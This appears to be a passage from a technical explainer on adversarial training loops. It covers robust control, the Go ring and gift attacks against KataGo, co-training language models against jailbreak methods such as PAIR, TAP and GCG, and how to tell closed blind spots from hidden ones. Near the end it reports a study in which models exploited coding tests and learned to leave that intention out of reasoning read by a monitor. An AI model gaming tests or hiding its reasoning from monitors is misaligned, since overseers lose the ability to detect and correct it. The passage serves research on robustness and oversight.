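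In their remedy, the agent takes one small step at a time, and the adversary retrains to its best response after each step. They prove that this reaches the equilibrium and keeps the system stable throughout if the agent starts from a rule against which the adversary has a finite best response. Simultaneous steps from such a rule also worked in their simulations. To find such a rule, they first adjust k to reduce how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. An engineer can compute that amplification for a linear system. They leave nonlinear systems, including any with a neural network policy, to later work.

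### When the adversary is too strong

The adversary's penalty for disturbances also determines whether the agent can win at all. In the same example, the rule k = 6 best resists steady or alternating pushes, and a push of w = 1 then adds 0.83 per step to the agent's loss. If the adversary's penalty for that push were smaller than 0.83 per step, no rule of this form could prevent it from gaining by disturbing the system. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives the general condition and notes that when it fails, the adversary may supply arbitrarily large disturbances.

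With neural networks, the result is total pessimism or a policy that never starts learning. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. Such an adversary also biases the experience the policy learns from and can leave the policy less robust than before.

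Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, change what the adversary is after. Their adversary maximises

α · (−R_policy) + (1 − α) · R_best

where R_policy is the policy's return in the environment the adversary creates, and R_best is the highest return that any policy could get there. Suppose the adversary can ice a road or block it. On ice the current policy earns 3 and the best possible driver earns 8, while on a blocked road everyone earns 0. At α = 1 the adversary blocks the road, which teaches the policy nothing. At α = 0.5 ice is worth 2.5 to the adversary and the blockade 0, so it chooses ice. The drawback is that someone has to estimate R_best, which Huang and colleagues do by training a third agent. That works when the third agent can practise in the created environment. With only a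 fixed dataset, its return would come from the same learned model that the policy exploits.

### The argument that the race ends

Even if the two players don't cycle or collapse, the policy may keep finding new blind spots. The case for expecting this to stop rests on four premises:

1. Each round closes at least one blind spot.
2. There are few blind spots.
3. Closing one opens no other.
4. The policy cannot return to one that an earlier round closed.

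If all four hold and there are N blind spots, the race ends after at most N rounds. Some results in the earlier sections are consistent with this. Adv-RM's search stopped succeeding after two rounds, and the gains from iterated RLHF flattened after three. But a search can also stop succeeding because it is too weak.

The board game Go allows a harder test, in which the defender has every advantage. The rules determine who won, so labels are free and exact. The best programs play far better than any human, and a program can train against as many opponents as its developers can afford.

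### Nine rounds of retraining in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo, although human amateurs easily beat the adversary.

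KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with such rings. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against them.

They also ran their own loop of nine rounds. In each round, the defending program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. Then the adversary trained against the improved defender. As a third defence, they built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network was the cause of the weakness.

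The table lists results for new adversaries, including some from the project's web pages, *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training*. "Visits" measure how much the defender searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for the December 2023 version at 64 visits.

| Defender | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
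| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | The loop's next adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Trained from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Trained from an early checkpoint | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

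In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board forbids it to recapture. The adversary that found this attack used 6% as much compute as KataGo's training.

The adversary from the early checkpoint is the more informative result about the loop, because it had never played against any of the intermediate defenders. It used less than 5% of the final defender's compute. Its low win rate at 4,096 visits shows that the loop helped, since the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high search. But the loop's next adversary still won 42% of games at sixteen times as many visits, so more search did not eliminate the vulnerability.

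In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a later defence, a network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers. It reduced the ring attack's estimated probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 existing games supplied by the attack's discoverers and did not train a new adversary. KataGo's retrained versions had also done well against the old attack, so the result is only weak evidence of how the network would fare against a new one.

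### How the premises fare

The first premise mostly holds in Go. At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, but it rarely reached 100% and remained vulnerable with very little search. The premise depends heavily on true labels. For example, refitting with a state labeled as unknown can move the policy away from that state without correcting its estimate.

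The second premise fails. All the adversaries in the nine-round loop used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences are trivial to a person, but a repair for one version carried over poorly to the next. Suppose a blind spot can vary in ten features with two settings each, which gives 1,024 versions. If each repair generalises across seven of the features, eight rounds are enough. If each repair fixes only the version the adversary found, the race takes 1,024 rounds. The number of versions is finite in both cases, but the length of the race depends on how far each repair generalises.

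This problem is worse when the relevant cases are rare in training. A comment on the post *Go has been un-solved* estimates that before KataGo's developer added ring positions, they appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of training games, too seldom for the network to learn a general rule. Adding a few tenths of a percent changed its judgements of many such positions within two months, but someone had to know about rings to add them.

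The third premise looks better than one might expect. The loop's last adversary beat the final defender and every earlier version, so the weakness it used was probably present from the start rather than created by a repair. But a model with too little capacity can't be right everywhere, as Gauthier and colleagues argued for reward models, so correcting it in one place can move the error to another.

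Developers can largely ensure that the fourth premise holds by keeping old examples in the training data. The final defender still beat all the earlier adversaries, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to a training window long enough to include games from every round. Without old examples, nothing prevents a return to earlier strategies, which is almost all that happens in the two-number game.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is false in Go. The weaker claim that each round increases the computing needed to find the next exploit still holds. Within the loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

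The Go results may also be too pessimistic a guide to ordinary policy training. A Go adversary only looks for weaknesses, and Bukharin and colleagues' dedicated search fooled a reward model far more often than an ordinary policy did. A developer may therefore reach a point where the policy finds no more blind spots even though many remain. Training the policy for longer or using a more capable one can then uncover more of them.

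Results for language models are more encouraging than those for Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a model together with an attacker that writes prompts to elicit harmful answers, then tests it with attack methods that adapt to the model but took no part in training. Co-training reduced the success rate of PAIR from 45.0% to 7.2% and that of TAP from 48.8% to 10.0%. Both methods write readable prompts. For GCG, which uses the model's gradients and often produces unreadable text, the rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. These improvements are large, but the tests were weaker than those in Go, where each new adversary trained at length against one particular defender.

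### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping old examples | A return to a repaired blind spot | Storage, and part of the network's capacity |
| Training against past opponents | Cycling | Running many saved opponents |
| Different learning speeds | Trouble from an opponent that lags behind | Many fast updates for each slow one |
| Gradient penalty | Cycling near the equilibrium | Slow learning if too strong, blurred boundaries |
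| Anticipating the response | Exploiting an opponent that is about to change | Second derivatives, or approximations to them |
| Restarting the policy | Carrying an exploit into the next round | Repeating earlier training |

Training against past opponents works because a cycle averages out. Over one circuit of the two-number game, x and y both average close to 0, the equilibrium that the players never reach. A player that responds to its opponent's whole history therefore faces a much steadier target. Tseng and colleagues suggest such methods for Go, which might reveal strategies like the ring attack without anyone pointing them out. A developer who wants the behaviour of the average policy has to store the individual policies and choose among them at random, because the average is not itself a trained network.

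Training the two players at different speeds helps less than its popularity suggests. In the two-number game without a cost, 100 simultaneous steps increase the distance from equilibrium 1.64 times when the speeds are equal, and more than a hundredfold when the penalty player is ten times faster. Mescheder and colleagues also found that using two speeds did not help in their small GAN. A faster player helps only if it has a finite best response that shifts gradually. With a cost of c = 1, the penalty player's best response is y = −x. If the penalty player reaches that response before each policy step, x shrinks by 10% per step and the game converges. Zhang and colleagues' remedy relies on the same condition.

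When a policy operates near danger, a gradient penalty can flatten the score where it should change steeply. For example, if the recorded states include the edge of a cliff, the penalty makes the score change too gradually there.

Anticipation can stabilise a game that has no cost at all. Huang and colleagues' update, like ROMBRL's, adds the effect of the opponent's expected response to the policy's gradient. This requires dividing by the curvature of the opponent's objective, which in the two-number game is zero, so they add a constant κ to it. The policy's update then becomes

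x ← x + 0.1 · (y − x/κ)

With κ = 1, the distance falls to about 1% of its starting value in 100 steps. A large κ removes this effect and restores the ordinary gradient. Large networks need an approximation, as with ROMBRL.

Restarting the policy was the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The Go results suggest restarting the attacker as well. In the nine-round loop, several adversaries got stuck and won few games, while the one restarted from an early checkpoint found a working attack with little compute.

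Restarting an attacker is the only one of these remedies that searches for blind spots missed in the current contest between policy and penalty. Those blind spots can remain even when the contest converges fully.

### Telling a closed gap from a hidden one

When the policy stops exploiting the penalty, the blind spot may be gone, or the policy may have stopped finding it. The loop's results look the same in both cases. In the Go experiments, the defenders from rounds five, six and eight seemed robust because their adversaries won relatively few games. The final adversary then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders were no more robust than the last defender, and that their adversaries had got stuck during training.

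Repairing a gap can also make it harder to see. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning on coding tasks and caught it exploiting the tests. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models learned to leave the intention out of their reasoning and kept exploiting the tests. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that any measure used to stop or steer training comes under the same pressure as the reward. A monitor therefore gives better evidence if its output never influences the policy's training.

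As with the query rules described earlier, a loop that requests labels only where the penalty is high misses blind spots, where the penalty is wrongly low, so the developer also needs labels for randomly chosen steps. Labels used to train the estimator can't show whether the repair generalises, because the estimator will fit them either way. The developer therefore has to keep the random labels out of the refit and collect new ones if they are ever used for training.

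Random labels cover only what the current policy does. To find out whether a different policy could still exploit the estimator, a developer has to train a new attacker from a different starting point and have an outside source judge what it finds. In Go the rules provide this judgement. The defender's own evaluation would not do, because it misjudges exactly the positions in question. The two tests together separate the possibilities:

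| Random labels on the current policy | New attacker | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors | Not needed | The policy is exploiting a blind spot now |
| No large errors | Succeeds | The gap is hidden, and further training may reach it |
| No large errors | Fails | The gap is closed to attackers of that strength |

The last row holds only for the amount of compute and the kinds of attack that the developer tried. A useful report therefore states how much compute the attacker used and how its success rate changed with more. Against the final Go defender at 256 visits, the new adversary's win rate passed 60% after about 500 GPU-days, so a developer who stopped the test much earlier could have recorded the gap as closed.
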